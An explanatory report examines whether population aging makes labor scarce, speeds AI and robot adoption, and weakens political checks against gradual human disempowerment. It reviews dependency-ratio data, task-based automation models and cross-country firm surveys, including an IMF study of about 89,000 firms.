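# Will aging populations speed AI deployment and weaken resistance to human disempowerment?

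## The argument linking aging to AI and to human disempowerment

Population aging is a rise in the share of older people in a society, caused by people living longer and having fewer children. According to *The Senior Bulge* (Cosgrove, Ganesan and colleagues, 2025), every part of the world except sub-Saharan Africa is aging or soon will be. As populations age, the working-age population grows more slowly or shrinks, and some governments and companies propose to make up the difference with artificial intelligence (AI). This raises the economic question of whether aging will speed the spread of AI, and the political question of whether people in aging societies will be less able or less inclined to prevent a loss of their influence to AI systems and whoever controls them.

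Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang (2026) write in *From Labor Scarcity to AI Society* that East Asian policymakers already treat AI as a workforce strategy rather than a threat. Japan's economy ministry, for instance, hopes the country will hold 30% of the world market for physical AI (AI that controls robots, vehicles and other machines) by 2040 (Fortune, 2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has called robots "AI immigrants" that can ease a global labor shortage (Firstpost, 2026). Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, made a stronger claim in April 2024, predicting that the social problems of substituting machines for humans would be "far easier in those countries that have declining populations" (quoted in The Sociable). Both men lead firms that stand to gain from spending on AI, so their remarks are better evidence of how business leaders make the case than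 of whether it is true. A more cautious editorial from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, describes a shift from a shortage of jobs to a shortage of workers but denies that AI is a "silver bullet" for the worker shortage.

Fink meant his prediction as good news. The worry is that people who let machines take over their work without much objection may also lose a source of political power, since rulers who need people's labor have a reason to treat them well.

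### How fast societies are aging

The usual measure of population aging is the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people aged 65 and over per 100 people aged 15 to 64. A ratio of 50 means there are two people of working age for each older person. Some statisticians start working age at 20 instead, which raises the ratio by a few points. Bassanini, Farchy and colleagues (2025) do this in the OECD's *Employment Outlook*. They put the OECD average at 19 in 1980 and 31 in 2023, and project 52 for 2060.

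Measured against the population aged 15 to 64, Japan's ratio rose from 13.4 in 1980 to 50.7 in 2024, according to FRED's *Age Dependency Ratio*, a World Bank series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes. FRED's 2024 ratios for other countries were 36.9 for Germany, 27.7 for the United States, 27.5 for South Korea and 21.2 for China. The ratio for all OECD members was 28.8.

Those figures don't show how widely the pace of aging varies. The numbers below come from the OECD's *Demographic old-age to working-age ratio*, which here counts ages 20 to 64 as working age. The last column is a projection.

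| | 1994 | 2024 | 2054 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 22.6 | 54.9 | 80.0 |
| South Korea | 9.0 | 29.3 | 84.5 |
| China | 10.1 | 23.1 | 64.2 |
| Germany | 24.1 | 39.8 | 59.7 |
| United States | 21.0 | 30.8 | 42.9 |
| OECD average (each country counts equally) | 20.8 | 32.6 | 55.2 |

Thirty years ago, Germany's population was older than Japan's. South Korea's population is still slightly younger than that of the United States, but it should be the oldest in the OECD by 2054. In 2084, South Korea is projected to have 122 people over 65 for every 100 people of working age.

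These projections are more reliable than most because everyone who will be 65 or older in 2060 is already alive. Bassanini and colleagues note that United Nations forecasts give at least a 90% probability of a significant rise by 2060 in every OECD country except Israel. The exact levels are less certain because they depend on births and migration. The OECD's ratio for Germany in 2050 is 8 points lower when it uses the European Union's population projections instead of the UN's.

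### Fewer people of working age, but not always fewer workers

The workforce is everyone who has a job or is looking for one, so it can grow even while the working-age population, which is defined only by age, shrinks. Bassanini and colleagues project that the OECD's population aged 20 to 64 will fall by 8% between 2023 and 2060, and South Korea's by up to 46%. Over the same period, they expect the share of all people in the OECD who have a job to fall only from 48.1% to 46.2%. A rising employment rate among people of working age partly offsets the steep drop in their share of the population. The rate rises because the cohorts now entering middle age work more than the cohorts they replace, and without that rise the fall in the share of people with a job would be 1.6 percentage points larger.

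Policy can raise the employment rate further. In the same projections, aging cuts the growth of GDP per person from 1.0% a year to 0.6%. Closing the employment gap between men and women would restore 0.2 percentage points. About half of OECD countries could gain at least as much if their older workers left employment as slowly as those in the best-performing tenth of countries. Even high migration would add only 0.13 points in the median country, compared with no net migration. Bassanini and colleagues call these targets very ambitious, and estimate that reaching two-thirds of them would offset 70% of the loss.

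Japan has already done much of this. Its working-age population has been shrinking since the 1990s (World Economic Forum, *These are the countries most affected by the decline in working age populations*, 2021). Yet an average of 68.28 million people had jobs in 2025, 4.52 million more than ten years earlier. Iizuka (2026), in *Changing Employment Structure of Japan*, attributes the increase to women and older people. About 9.4 million workers, roughly one in seven, were 65 or over, based on the 58.9 million aged 15 to 64 in FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*. Employers also reported a record 2.57 million foreign workers in October 2025. Meanwhile, the core workforce, aged 25 to 54, shrank from 41.9 million in 2021 to 41.1 million in 2025, according to FRED.

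Japan's record number of workers in 2024 did not bring a significant rise in hours worked, according to Nippon.com's *Seniors and Women Boost Japan's Labor Force to Record High*. The reserve of women and older people who could join the workforce is also finite, since each woman who takes a job leaves fewer to recruit, and people in their seventies will eventually stop working. Aging also increases the demand for labor while reducing the supply. By Iizuka's figures, social insurance, welfare and care services alone added 960,000 workers over the decade.

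### Robots, generative AI and agents

Automation, the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before, is far older than AI. Industrial robots are programmable machines that weld, paint or move parts, mostly in factories, and many simply repeat a fixed sequence. About 4.66 million were operating in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Generative AI produces text, images or computer code on request. According to *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), most people had adopted it within three years of its release, and it spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. AI agents are systems, usually built on generative models, that carry out a task over many steps by operating software, checking the result and trying again.

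As of December 2026, AI agents working alone or in large teams often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of those companies' research. This is all computer work, but much of the work that aging societies need is physical, such as lifting a patient out of bed. Agents cannot do that, so physical AI matters more to the argument than the agents' record in software suggests.

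The difference between robots and agents also limits how well evidence about robots applies to agents. Long-running statistics on aging and automation count factory robots, which compete with machine operators and welders. Agents compete with programmers and clerks, who may be plentiful even in a country with a severe shortage of nurses.

Aging mainly affects AI deployment, which is the use of AI systems by firms, households and governments. It has less effect on AI development, which is the creation of more capable systems. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop the most advanced systems. A nursing home in Osaka that cannot find staff may buy an AI system sooner, but the purchase contributes to development only by adding a little to the revenue that pays for research.

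### Two ways to lose influence

Human disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's ability to influence the economy, the state and their own future. In many accounts it happens suddenly, when AI systems outmaneuver people and seize control. In gradual disempowerment, a term that came into use in 2025, people lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing their participation. This can happen without an abrupt jump in capability or an AI system that seeks power. Machines only have to become more competitive than people in one function after another, including labor, decision-making, art and companionship. Firms and governments that keep people in those functions fall behind those that do not. Each replacement may look sensible to whoever makes it, but together the replacements remove one reason institutions have served human needs, which is that they could not run without people.

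Concentrated AI control means that a few people or organizations direct the AI systems on which a society depends. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, can happen among thousands of competing firms with nobody in charge, and can eventually take influence from executives and ministers too. Either can occur without the other, but they are easy to confuse because political checks protect against both. A political check is anything that can stop or remove those in power, such as elections, courts, strikes, protest, or refusal by soldiers and officials. Several of these checks depend on leverage, the influence people have because others need their work, taxes, service or votes.

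### The four links

The argument from aging to disempowerment runs as follows:

1. Aging makes labor scarce.
2. Labor scarcity speeds AI deployment.
3. Aging societies resist the substitution of AI for human workers less than younger societies do.
4. As a result, political checks on whoever controls AI weaken.

Labor scarcity, the first link in the argument, means a shortage of workers that raises wages or leaves jobs unfilled. Rising pay and lasting vacancies in the countries and occupations that are aging fastest would support this link. Flat pay or a large enough supply of women, older people and migrants would weaken it. Current evidence is mixed. In April 2025, a quarter of service firms and a sixth of industrial firms in the euro area said a lack of labor was limiting production. Those shares were higher than in 2019 even though the economy was weaker, but wages were barely keeping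 up with inflation, according to the OECD editorial. Adnkronos' *Japan Job Availability Down for 3rd Year in FY 2025* (2026) reports that openings per registered job seeker in Japan fell for a third year in fiscal 2025, to 1.2, as companies facing higher prices and minimum wages were slow to hire, although labor shortages persisted.

Employers' complaints of labor shortages are weaker evidence, because a company that would have replaced its workers anyway also has reason to cite a shortage. In March 2026 the engineering company Siemens told a US Senate subcommittee that industrial AI could help with more than 400,000 open manufacturing jobs. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) cites this testimony and objects that a shortage in one sector can coexist with a weak labor market elsewhere, and that AI is now both a proposed remedy for shortages and part of a wider effort to cut staff.

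That objection also applies to the second link, where it is hard to separate scarcity from other motives for deploying AI. If scarcity drives deployment, firms and regions that lose workers should afterward adopt AI faster than otherwise similar ones. A simple correlation is not enough to show this. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* notes that the countries with the highest old-age dependency ratios have the most robots per worker. But Japan and Germany also have large car industries, which would use many robots at any age structure. Evidence that younger countries adopted AI just as fast, or that firms short of staff mostly moved abroad or turned customers away, would count against the link. Bassanini and colleagues describe how aging could also slow the spread of new methods, even while shortages encourage it, because aging societies may see fewer new firms and their workers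 change jobs less.

Fink's remark is a version of the third link, which rests on the intuition that a machine that fills an empty post takes nobody's job. Supporting this link would require evidence that, at similar levels of exposure to AI, survey respondents in older societies accept replacement more readily, or unions and legislators there put up fewer obstacles. Legislatures are worth examining because governments can act before stable groups of winners and losers have formed, as *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) argues in a study of 33 parliaments. They can subsidize adoption, or they can restrict it and give workers rights over automated decisions. Evidence that older countries leaned toward restriction, or that older citizens were more hostile to AI, would count against the link. Across 13 Western European countries, all of them aging, people more vulnerable to industrial robots gave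 more support to radical-right parties, according to research by Anelli, Colantone and Stanig cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. This finding suggests that aging does not remove resistance altogether, but it cannot show whether aging weakens resistance because it does not compare older countries with younger ones.

The fourth link is the hardest to test, because no society has yet replaced most of its workers, soldiers and officials with machines. The only available evidence is indirect, such as whether governments that needed their people less, for whatever reason, also gave them fewer rights, and whether older populations protest less or defend democratic institutions less. Cases in which people kept their influence after others stopped needing their work would count against the link. Retired people may be such a case,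 since they cannot strike but vote in large numbers. The fourth link is also in tension with the first. Scarce workers can bargain harder, so aging should at first increase their leverage, and the fourth link holds only if AI becomes a good enough substitute to reverse that gain.

Each link could fail without refuting the others. If Japan and its neighbors found enough workers, the first link would fail there, but companies might still deploy AI because it is cheap, and the political danger would then be the same in young countries as in old ones. Aging could also speed deployment through weaker resistance alone, even without a labor shortage, or through shortages alone, even if people resisted AI as much as they do elsewhere. If political checks proved strong, the economic links could all hold and aging societies would have more machines without human disempowerment.

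## Economic models of how aging affects automation

Most economic models of automation are task-based. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks and assume that a firm assigns each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. In these models, aging makes labor scarcer and raises wages, which could speed AI deployment by making AI the cheaper option for more tasks. Higher wages make no difference for a task if AI was already cheaper or is still more expensive.

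### The choice between a worker and a machine

Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and makes 10 units of a product in that time, so each unit costs the firm $2.00. A robot can make the same product for $2.40 a unit, so the firm keeps the worker. Then older colleagues retire, few young people apply, and competing employers bid the wage up to $25. Each unit the worker makes now costs $2.50, and the firm buys the robot.

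More generally, the firm automates a task when

W / A > P

where W is the hourly wage, A is the number of units a worker makes in an hour, and P is the machine's cost per unit. The break-even wage is A × P, or $24 in the example. Once the robot is on the market, the wage in that task cannot stay above $24, because above that level the robot does the same work for less. Scarcity can still win these workers a raise of up to $4, but not the $5 they would have gained without the robot. To earn more, they would have to move to a task that the robot cannot do.

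If the robot's cost falls to $1.60 a unit, the break-even wage drops to $16. The firm then automates at the original wage of $20, whether or not anyone retires.

| | Hourly wage | Worker's cost per unit | Robot's cost per unit | Cheaper option | Break-even wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | $20 | $2.00 | $2.40 | Worker | $24 |
| After the shortage | $25 | $2.50 | $2.40 | Robot | $24 |
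| Cheaper robot, no shortage | $20 | $2.00 | $1.60 | Robot | $16 |

Aging therefore matters most for tasks that are close to the break-even point. In this example, it changes whether the firm automates only if the robot costs between $2.00 and $2.50 a unit. At $5.00 a unit, the wage would have to pass $50 before the firm automated, and retirements could not plausibly push it that high. If AI gets cheaper quickly, many tasks may become worth automating before retirements have much effect on wages, and old and young countries with similar wages would automate them at about the same time.

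The cost of machines also caps how much a labor shortage can raise wages, which limits the extra bargaining power that aging should give workers. The cap falls whenever machines get cheaper, but it applies only to tasks that machines can do. If no robot can safely lift a patient out of bed, a shortage of nurses can keep raising nurses' pay until hospitals and families can't afford more.

### Why the ratio of older to middle-aged workers matters

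The simple model treats the list of tasks that machines can do as fixed. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) lets that list grow in response to wages. In its model of directed technological change, a shortage of one kind of worker affects what companies invent as well as what companies buy.

The model simplifies the workforce into two groups. Middle-aged workers, who here include younger ones, do production tasks that require strength and dexterity, while older workers do service and support tasks. Machines compete only with the middle-aged group, so the incentive to automate depends on the ratio of older to middle-aged workers, not on the size of the workforce. For example, a country that lost a tenth of each group would have no new reason to automate.

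When the ratio rises, production workers become scarcer and their wage goes up, while the wage of older workers falls. The production wage then passes the break-even point in more industries, so firms there adopt existing machines. The higher wage also makes it more profitable to invent machines for further tasks, so companies that sell automation technology develop more of it. The response is strongest in industries that rely heavily on production workers and in those whose tasks engineers find easy to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo's data on robots fit these predictions, but they found no such effect for computers.

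The effect on productivity could go either way. With technology held fixed, the change in output per worker as the workforce ages has the same sign as

V − W + P × (change in machines per worker)

where V is the older workers' wage, W is now the middle-aged workers' wage, and P is the rental price of a machine. Wages stand in for what each worker produces. Because earnings usually peak when people are in their forties, V is probably lower than W, and replacing a middle-aged worker with an older one reduces output. Extra machines push the other way, and so do the new kinds of machine that high wages encourage companies to invent. The total depends on which effect is larger.

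Labor's share of income is the part of output's value that goes to workers rather than to the owners of machines and other capital. When a machine takes over a task, the payment for that task goes to the machine's owner. As the workforce ages, machines take over more tasks in industries that are easy to automate, so labor's share falls in those industries relative to others, even as their relative productivity rises. Hourly wages can still rise while labor's share falls.

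Whether the scarce workers lose pay depends partly on where the machines come from. Automation takes over some of production workers' tasks, which lowers their wage, but it also cuts costs and expands output, which raises demand for the tasks they still do. The loss is larger than the gain when a machine is only slightly cheaper than a worker, as is often the case when firms adopt machines because aging has just pushed the wage past break-even. In the example above, the robot saves the firm only 4% and holds the wage to $24 instead of $25, which is still more than the $20 that workers earned before the shortage. Acemoglu and Restrepo show more generally that when a country develops and adopts robots because of its own aging, the robots never push wages below their level before the aging.

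The guarantee does not cover a country that imports machines developed elsewhere. A foreign robot that costs $1.60 a unit can push the wage down to $16 or force workers out of the task. Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so many aging countries will import AI, and their workers may face this risk.

A theory about factory robots also may not apply to AI that does office work. If AI mainly replaced older workers in support jobs, aging would increase the supply of workers it could replace and weaken the incentive to deploy it. However, *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, an OECD paper based on a survey of adult skills, finds that exposure to automation by AI is higher among younger workers and declines rapidly with age. Aging would then make the workers AI could replace scarcer, as in the robot model. But exposure measures which tasks AI could do, not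 which workers firms have replaced.

*Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) argues that the productivity gains have outweighed the losses. It finds that countries with lower birth rates had faster growth in GDP per working-age adult, and attributes this to labor-saving technology prompted by a scarcity of younger workers. A post on the economics blog Noahpinion objects that people are customers as well as workers, so a firm in a shrinking country has less reason to buy robots because fewer people will buy what the robots make. The 2021 model cannot settle this point because it assumes that the cost of inventing a machine rises in proportion to the value of the industry's output, which cancels out the advantage of a large market. The 2026 paper does offer some evidence, finding that declines in the number of younger people, rather than in total population, drive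 its results.

### Longer lives, more saving and AI capital

Both models so far treat the price of machines as fixed. A general-equilibrium model solves for wages, interest rates and the return on machines together, because each affects the others. James Wabenga Yango's *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* uses such a model, in which aging increases investment in AI without making labor scarce.

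People in the model live for up to two periods. In the first, they work and decide how much to save and how many children to have. Each child takes time away from paid work. Those who survive into the second period live on their savings. Firms combine labor, ordinary capital such as buildings, and AI capital, a separate stock of equipment and software. All savings go into these two kinds of capital, and no money enters or leaves the country.

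Yango gives ordinary capital a 33% share in production and sets the chance of surviving into retirement at 93%. Yango also assumes that AI capital loses 12% of its value each period, compared with 8% for ordinary capital. The most important number is the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI. Yango sets it at 2, so when wages rise 1% relative to the price of AI, firms use 2% more AI relative to labor.

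This calibration fits an aging society badly in one respect, because each household in the model produces two new households, making every generation of workers twice as large as the one before. Aging in the model means only that people live longer, and the workforce grows fast even though the old-age dependency ratio is 46.5, not far below Japan's.

Yango then compares a rise in the productivity of AI with a rise in longevity, giving both disturbances the same standard deviation of 1%. These are the main responses:

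| | More productive AI | Longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +0.11% | +0.3% |
| Real wage | +0.027% | +0.14% |
| Return on AI capital | +0.43% | −0.11% |
| Real interest rate | +0.08% | −0.2% |
| Hours worked | slightly lower | higher |
| Number of children | slightly higher | −0.2% |

People who expect a longer retirement save more, which funds more of both kinds of capital. The extra capital makes each worker more productive, which raises wages, but it also lowers the return on capital. People also have fewer children, which leaves them more time for paid work. The stock of AI grows even though each worker supplies more labor. If this is how aging works in practice, a country could deploy more AI as it ages without having a labor shortage.

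The model also shows that wages can rise while labor's share of income falls. With hours and ordinary capital held fixed, a 10% larger stock of AI raises output by 1.38% and the wage by 0.35%, but lowers labor's share by 1.03%. In this calibration, AI raises the wage as long as the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor is below about 3, and lowers labor's share whenever the elasticity is above 1. If AI and labor are perfect substitutes, the wage equals the rental price of a unit of AI divided by the amount of labor that the unit replaces. This is the $24 cap applied to a whole economy, and it falls as AI accumulates.

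Yango considers the extreme case implausible because published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor run from about 0.4 to 1.3. Those estimates support the model's prediction that AI raises wages. However, most of them are below 1, and at those values AI would increase labor's share, which contradicts the model's other main prediction. The estimates are also a weak guide to AI because they describe capital in general, including office buildings, which are a less close substitute for a programmer than an AI agent that finishes a day's programming without help. Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce.

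The savings channel also lowers the break-even wage in the robot example. Suppose the whole $2.40 is the cost of owning the robot, made up of interest on its price plus 12% a year for wear and obsolescence. If aging lowers the interest rate from 4% to 2%, the yearly cost of ownership falls from 16% to 14% of the robot's price. This reduces the cost per unit from $2.40 to $2.10 and the break-even wage from $24 to $21. A much milder labor shortage would then lead the firm to automate, and workers could win a raise of only $1 before reaching the cap. Lower interest rates matter less for equipment that goes out of date quickly. If a computer chip lost 30% of its value each year, the same rate cut would reduce its ownership cost by only about 6%.

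Low interest rates don't guarantee that firms will invest. The International Monetary Fund's *G20 Background Note on Aging and Migration* describes aging societies in which saving rises and investment falls, which lowers interest rates but may also slow the spread of new technology. Lee and McKibbin (2026), in *Harnessing the Synergy of Artificial Intelligence (AI) And Human Capital Restructuring*, expect aging to lower interest rates in Asia but note that productivity gains from AI may partly offset this.

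Savings can also leave the country. If Japanese savers buy shares in American AI companies, aging in Japan helps pay for automation in the United States. Economists can't capture this with a model of one closed economy, so they need one that covers many countries. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (2026) uses such a model, grouping more than 150 countries into 17 regions, to study population change together with automation and AI.

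### How aging slows the spread of new technology

New technologies often arrive with new firms, and older societies start fewer of them. In *Misallocative Growth*, Engbom (2024) compared 68 local labor markets in Sweden between 1986 and 2018. A 1% rise in the share of workers under 45 raised firm creation by 1.21% and moves between employers by 0.99%. The result held when Engbom used past births to predict each area's age mix, so it does not simply reflect young people moving to prosperous towns. By these estimates, aging reduced firm creation in Sweden by 12%, about half of the actual 25% decline.

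Part of the reason is that older people are less likely to start a firm or change jobs. But Engbom found that people of any given age were also less likely to do so when those around them were older. In his model, experienced workers have had time to find jobs that suit them. They produce more with existing technology, which raises output, but they also give up more if they leave for a new firm with a better method. Entrepreneurs therefore introduce new methods more slowly. Raising the retirement age, one remedy for labor scarcity, makes this worse. In the model, an increase from 65 to 67 lowers the annual growth of output per worker by 0.06 percentage points.

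Engbom had applied an earlier version of the model to the United States. The Minneapolis Fed's *Has the US Economy Stagnated Because Its Work Force Aged* reports that aging accounted for 40% of the fall in firm creation between 1986 and 2016 and reduced annual growth by 0.3 percentage points. It is hard to know how much of this applies to AI, because the Swedish model contains no machines or other physical capital and so omits the incentive to replace scarce workers with robots. In the model, new technology also arrives only through new firms, whereas an established company can subscribe to an AI service without anyone changing jobs.

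Aging may also leave less new technology to adopt. In *Innovation in an Aging Economy*, Lehr (2023) studied local labor markets in the United States from 1980 to 2010, again using past births to isolate the effect of age. Where the workforce aged more, employment in research and development fell and inventors produced fewer patents per worker. Fewer people of each age working in research accounted for 89% of the fall in research employment, so a shortage of young inventors explains little of it. Lehr concludes that demand for inventions was weaker, because older workers have fewer years left to benefit from learning a new technology. Innovation also fell in areas whose foreign customers were aging, but not in areas whose foreign suppliers were. AI developers sell worldwide, so aging among their customers could reduce their incentive to invent even if their own engineers stayed young.

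Lehr's results are compatible with Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that aging countries develop more automation technology, because aging could reduce total innovation while shifting more of what remains toward labor-saving machines. A rising share of automation among new inventions would then not prove that firms are automating more. Nguyen (2026) raises this problem in *Aging Economies and AI Adoption* and then tests for it with data on firms.

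In *Population Aging and Inventive Activity* (2022), Irmen and Litina found that inventive activity first rises and then falls as a population ages, peaking at 24 to 27 older people per 100 of working age. Japan passed that range around 2003 and Germany around 2004, while China, at 21.2, has yet to reach it. Irmen and Litina suggest that aging societies first invent more to protect their standard of living, and later lose dynamism and the willingness to take risks. If they are right, the countries that most need labor-saving inventions are already past the age at which they invent most.

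Workers make a similar calculation when deciding whether to learn new technology. *The Impact of Technological Change on Older Workers* (Friedberg, 2003) found that approaching retirement, rather than age alone, explained why older Americans used computers less than workers in their prime. Learning a new system takes the same effort at any age, but someone who will retire in two years has little time to benefit from it. Employers may reason the same way. The NBER's *The IT Revolution and Labor Market Activity of Older Workers* suggests that some companies decided not to retrain people near the end of their careers. It also reports that when older workers' computer use lagged by 10 percentage points, their annual wages fell by at least 2.5%.

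Reluctance to retrain does not always slow automation. *Technological Change and Retirement Decisions of Older Workers* (1993) found that older men retired sooner when the pace of technological change rose unexpectedly, because the retraining they needed was a poor investment. Each early retirement leaves a post to fill, which adds to the labor shortage. The amount of retraining also depends on the type of AI. A hospital that introduces an AI system for patient records needs every nurse to learn it, including those about to retire. An insurance company that gives a retiring clerk's work to an AI agent needs only a remaining employee to supervise the agent. An aging workforce may therefore delay AI that helps people do their jobs without delaying AI that replaces them.

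## Statistics on aging and AI adoption across countries and firms

Aging could speed automation by making workers scarce, or slow it because older societies start fewer firms and retrain fewer workers. Comparisons across many countries can show which effect has been larger so far. Most of the evidence concerns factory machines, and little of it concerns AI.

### Robots in aging countries

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested their theory on country data about industrial robots from 1993 to 2014. They measured aging as the rise in the ratio of workers aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55. Where this ratio rose by 10 percentage points more, firms added 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of 3 per thousand over the whole period. They estimate that the gap in robot adoption between the United States and Germany would have been half as wide if the United States had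 aged as Germany did.

Aging alone accounted for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption across countries. The paper also gives a figure of close to half for robots and other automation technologies together. The 35% describes differences between countries, not the share of the world's robots that aging caused. Nearly two-thirds of those differences come from other factors, such as the size of a country's car industry.

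This correlation could mislead if technology affects aging. For instance, a country with booming, highly automated factories may attract young migrants, who keep its workforce young. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used an instrument, a variable that predicts aging but should have no other connection with robot adoption. Like Engbom in Sweden, they relied on past births, which later robot adoption could not have affected. The estimates were much the same, and they also held up after accounting for changes in education and women's employment.

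Firms seem to have adopted robots in anticipation of an aging workforce. Current and future aging predicted robot adoption, but past aging did not. For example, South Korea had 19.7 robots per thousand industrial workers in 2014, compared with 8.4 in the United States. South Korea's old-age dependency ratio was lower at the time, but its population was going to age faster.

Countries differ in many ways, so a comparison within one country is a useful check. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared about 700 US commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. No one had counted the robots in each zone, so they used the location of integrators, companies that install and reprogram robots. Zones that aged more had more integrator activity. Federal law and national economic policy can't explain this result because they are the same in every zone. The measure is indirect, though, since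 an integrator may also serve factories elsewhere.

It is less clear how far these findings apply to AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that aging countries also imported more automatic welding machines and numerically controlled machine tools, but they found no such effect for manual machine tools or computers. Generative AI could follow either pattern, since it resembles a computer when a chatbot helps an accountant but a robot when an agent does the accountant's job.

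Aging also leaves much of the variation in more recent robot counts unexplained. Digital Watch's *AI and robotics could offset impact of aging populations in Asia* gives 1,012 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in South Korea, 470 in China and 419 in Japan, against a world average of 162. China has overtaken Japan even though its old-age dependency ratio is less than half as high. Chinese firms may be preparing for rapid aging ahead, or they may simply have cheap robots and a government that promotes them.

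### The IMF study of 89,380 firms

Nguyen, an economist at the IMF, ran the first large cross-country test of whether individual firms in countries with older populations adopt more AI and automation. The test used the World Bank Enterprise Surveys, which covered 89,380 firms with at least five employees in 144 countries, not including Japan, between 2022 and 2025.

The surveys ask firms to describe any new or significantly improved process they have recently introduced, and 14,001 firms did so. Nguyen used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to sort the answers into explicit AI, automation or robotics without AI, and everything else. A Moldovan firm counted as an AI adopter because it had used AI to automate toy assembly, which workers used to do by hand. A German firm counted under automation because robots had taken over its welding. A Danish firm's new ordering software counted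 as neither because it did not directly replace labor.

This method found 1,656 adopters, or 1.9% of all firms. Only 221 of them, about one in 400 of all firms, explicitly described AI, so the study is mainly about conventional automation, despite its title. Nguyen classified 50 answers by hand and agreed with the model on 45. A keyword search found only 1,104 adopters but gave nearly the same estimated effect of aging.

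The method probably misses a lot of AI. A company whose clerks use a chatbot every day won't be counted as an adopter unless a manager thought of this as a new process and mentioned it in the interview. A factory that installed its robots in 2005 won't be counted either. This may be why South Korea, which has many robots, is not among the study's thirty countries with the highest adoption rates, although 1,518 South Korean firms took part.

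The regional averages show a loose connection with age:

| Region | Firms | Old-age dependency ratio | Adopted AI or automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 3,712 | 28.4 | 1.83% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 26,021 | 28.3 | 3.29% |
| East Asia and Pacific | 14,707 | 15.4 | 2.20% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 6,872 | 13.3 | 2.49% |
| South Asia | 11,607 | 10.2 | 0.16% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 10,072 | 7.6 | 0.67% |
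| Sub-Saharan Africa | 16,389 | 5.9 | 0.92% |

Nguyen labels the first group "High income: OECD", but its 3,712 firms exactly match the number surveyed in the United States and Canada. Firms there reported adoption at little more than half the European rate, although the average age was the same. South Asia's very low figure is partly due to timing. India and Bangladesh supplied 87% of its firms, and both held their surveys in 2022. ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year.

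Adoption varies even more between individual countries. Denmark had the highest rate, at 15.5%, three times that of Germany, which has an older population. China reached 7.9%. Mongolia, with 8 older people per 100 of working age, came ninth at 6.8%. Across all 144 countries, the old-age dependency ratio accounts for 18% of the variation in adoption rates, before adjusting for income.

Rich countries tend to be older and can also afford more machines, so Nguyen compared firms while holding constant their size and sector, the survey year, and their country's income, internet use and region. With these controls, an old-age dependency ratio ten points higher is associated with about 0.6 percentage points more adoption. That is roughly 30% above the base rate of 1.9%, but only six more firms in every thousand. The gap between large and small firms is three times as big, at 1.9 points.

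For explicit AI alone, a 10-point higher old-age dependency ratio is associated with an adoption rate about 0.1 percentage points higher, compared with a base rate of 0.2%. Because only 221 firms use explicit AI, this estimate is only marginally significant, so chance could have produced it more easily than the main result.

Nguyen also found that firms in older countries were more likely to report some kind of new product or process, though this result too was only marginally significant. Lehr's and Engbom's contrary findings rest on patents, research jobs and new firms, whereas the Enterprise Surveys count any improvement an existing firm reports, including one bought from a supplier. An aging country could therefore easily invent less while its firms buy more improvements from suppliers.

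Nguyen counted 589 firms that develop AI or automated products for customers. Only 82 of them were also among the 1,656 adopters, which use the technology in their own operations. Like adopters, these developers were more common in countries with older populations, in both services and manufacturing. A company that sells self-service checkouts, for example, has more potential buyers where shops can't find cashiers.

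### Whether aging causes the difference

Like Acemoglu and Restrepo, Nguyen used an instrument based on past births. People who were 40 to 44 in 2000 were 65 to 69 in 2025, whatever happened to the economy in between. Each country's age structure in 2000 therefore gives a prediction for 2025:

predicted ratio = 100 × (survivors of those aged 40 and over in 2000) / (survivors of those aged under 40 in 2000)

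Nguyen estimated the survivors by multiplying the size of each age group by the share of that age group worldwide who lived another 25 years. If a country should have 2 million survivors in the older group and 8 million in the younger, its predicted ratio is 25. Nguyen's method uses world survival rates because, with national rates, a rich country could have a high predicted ratio just because its hospitals were good, and countries with good hospitals may also have good technology. The younger group covers only ages 25 to 64 in 2025, because anyone younger was not yet born in 2000.

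With this instrument, a ten-point rise in old-age dependency raises adoption by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.7 in the same type of model without the instrument. (These figures follow from the coefficients in the paper's tables. Its text gives both figures ten times too small.) Nguyen argues that the instrument corrects for errors in population data that would otherwise make the estimate too low, and that the higher figure rules out the most worrying kind of bias.

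That second conclusion is too strong. The predicted ratio closely tracks the actual one and, together with the other variables, accounts for 96% of its variation. Any lasting trait of countries that began to age early could therefore inflate both estimates. Denmark and Switzerland, for example, had low birth rates long before most of the world, but they also had good schools and well-run companies. An instrument based on births can rule out AI as the cause of aging but, as Nguyen partly concedes in a footnote, it can't separate the effect of aging from the effects of whatever else has long accompanied low birth rates.

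The wage data are another reason for caution. Scarcity should make workers more expensive, and Nguyen found that ten more points of old-age dependency go with about 41% higher wages per worker, even between countries with similar incomes. Output per worker was 44% higher, and firms needed about 16% fewer workers for the same output. All three results fit the labor-scarcity argument, but they are implausibly large as effects of aging. If they were causal, the aging that the OECD projects for its members by 2060 would raise wages by more than 80%. Older countries in the sample probably have more skilled workers and different industries, which the comparison doesn't fully account for. These differences could also explain some of the extra automation.

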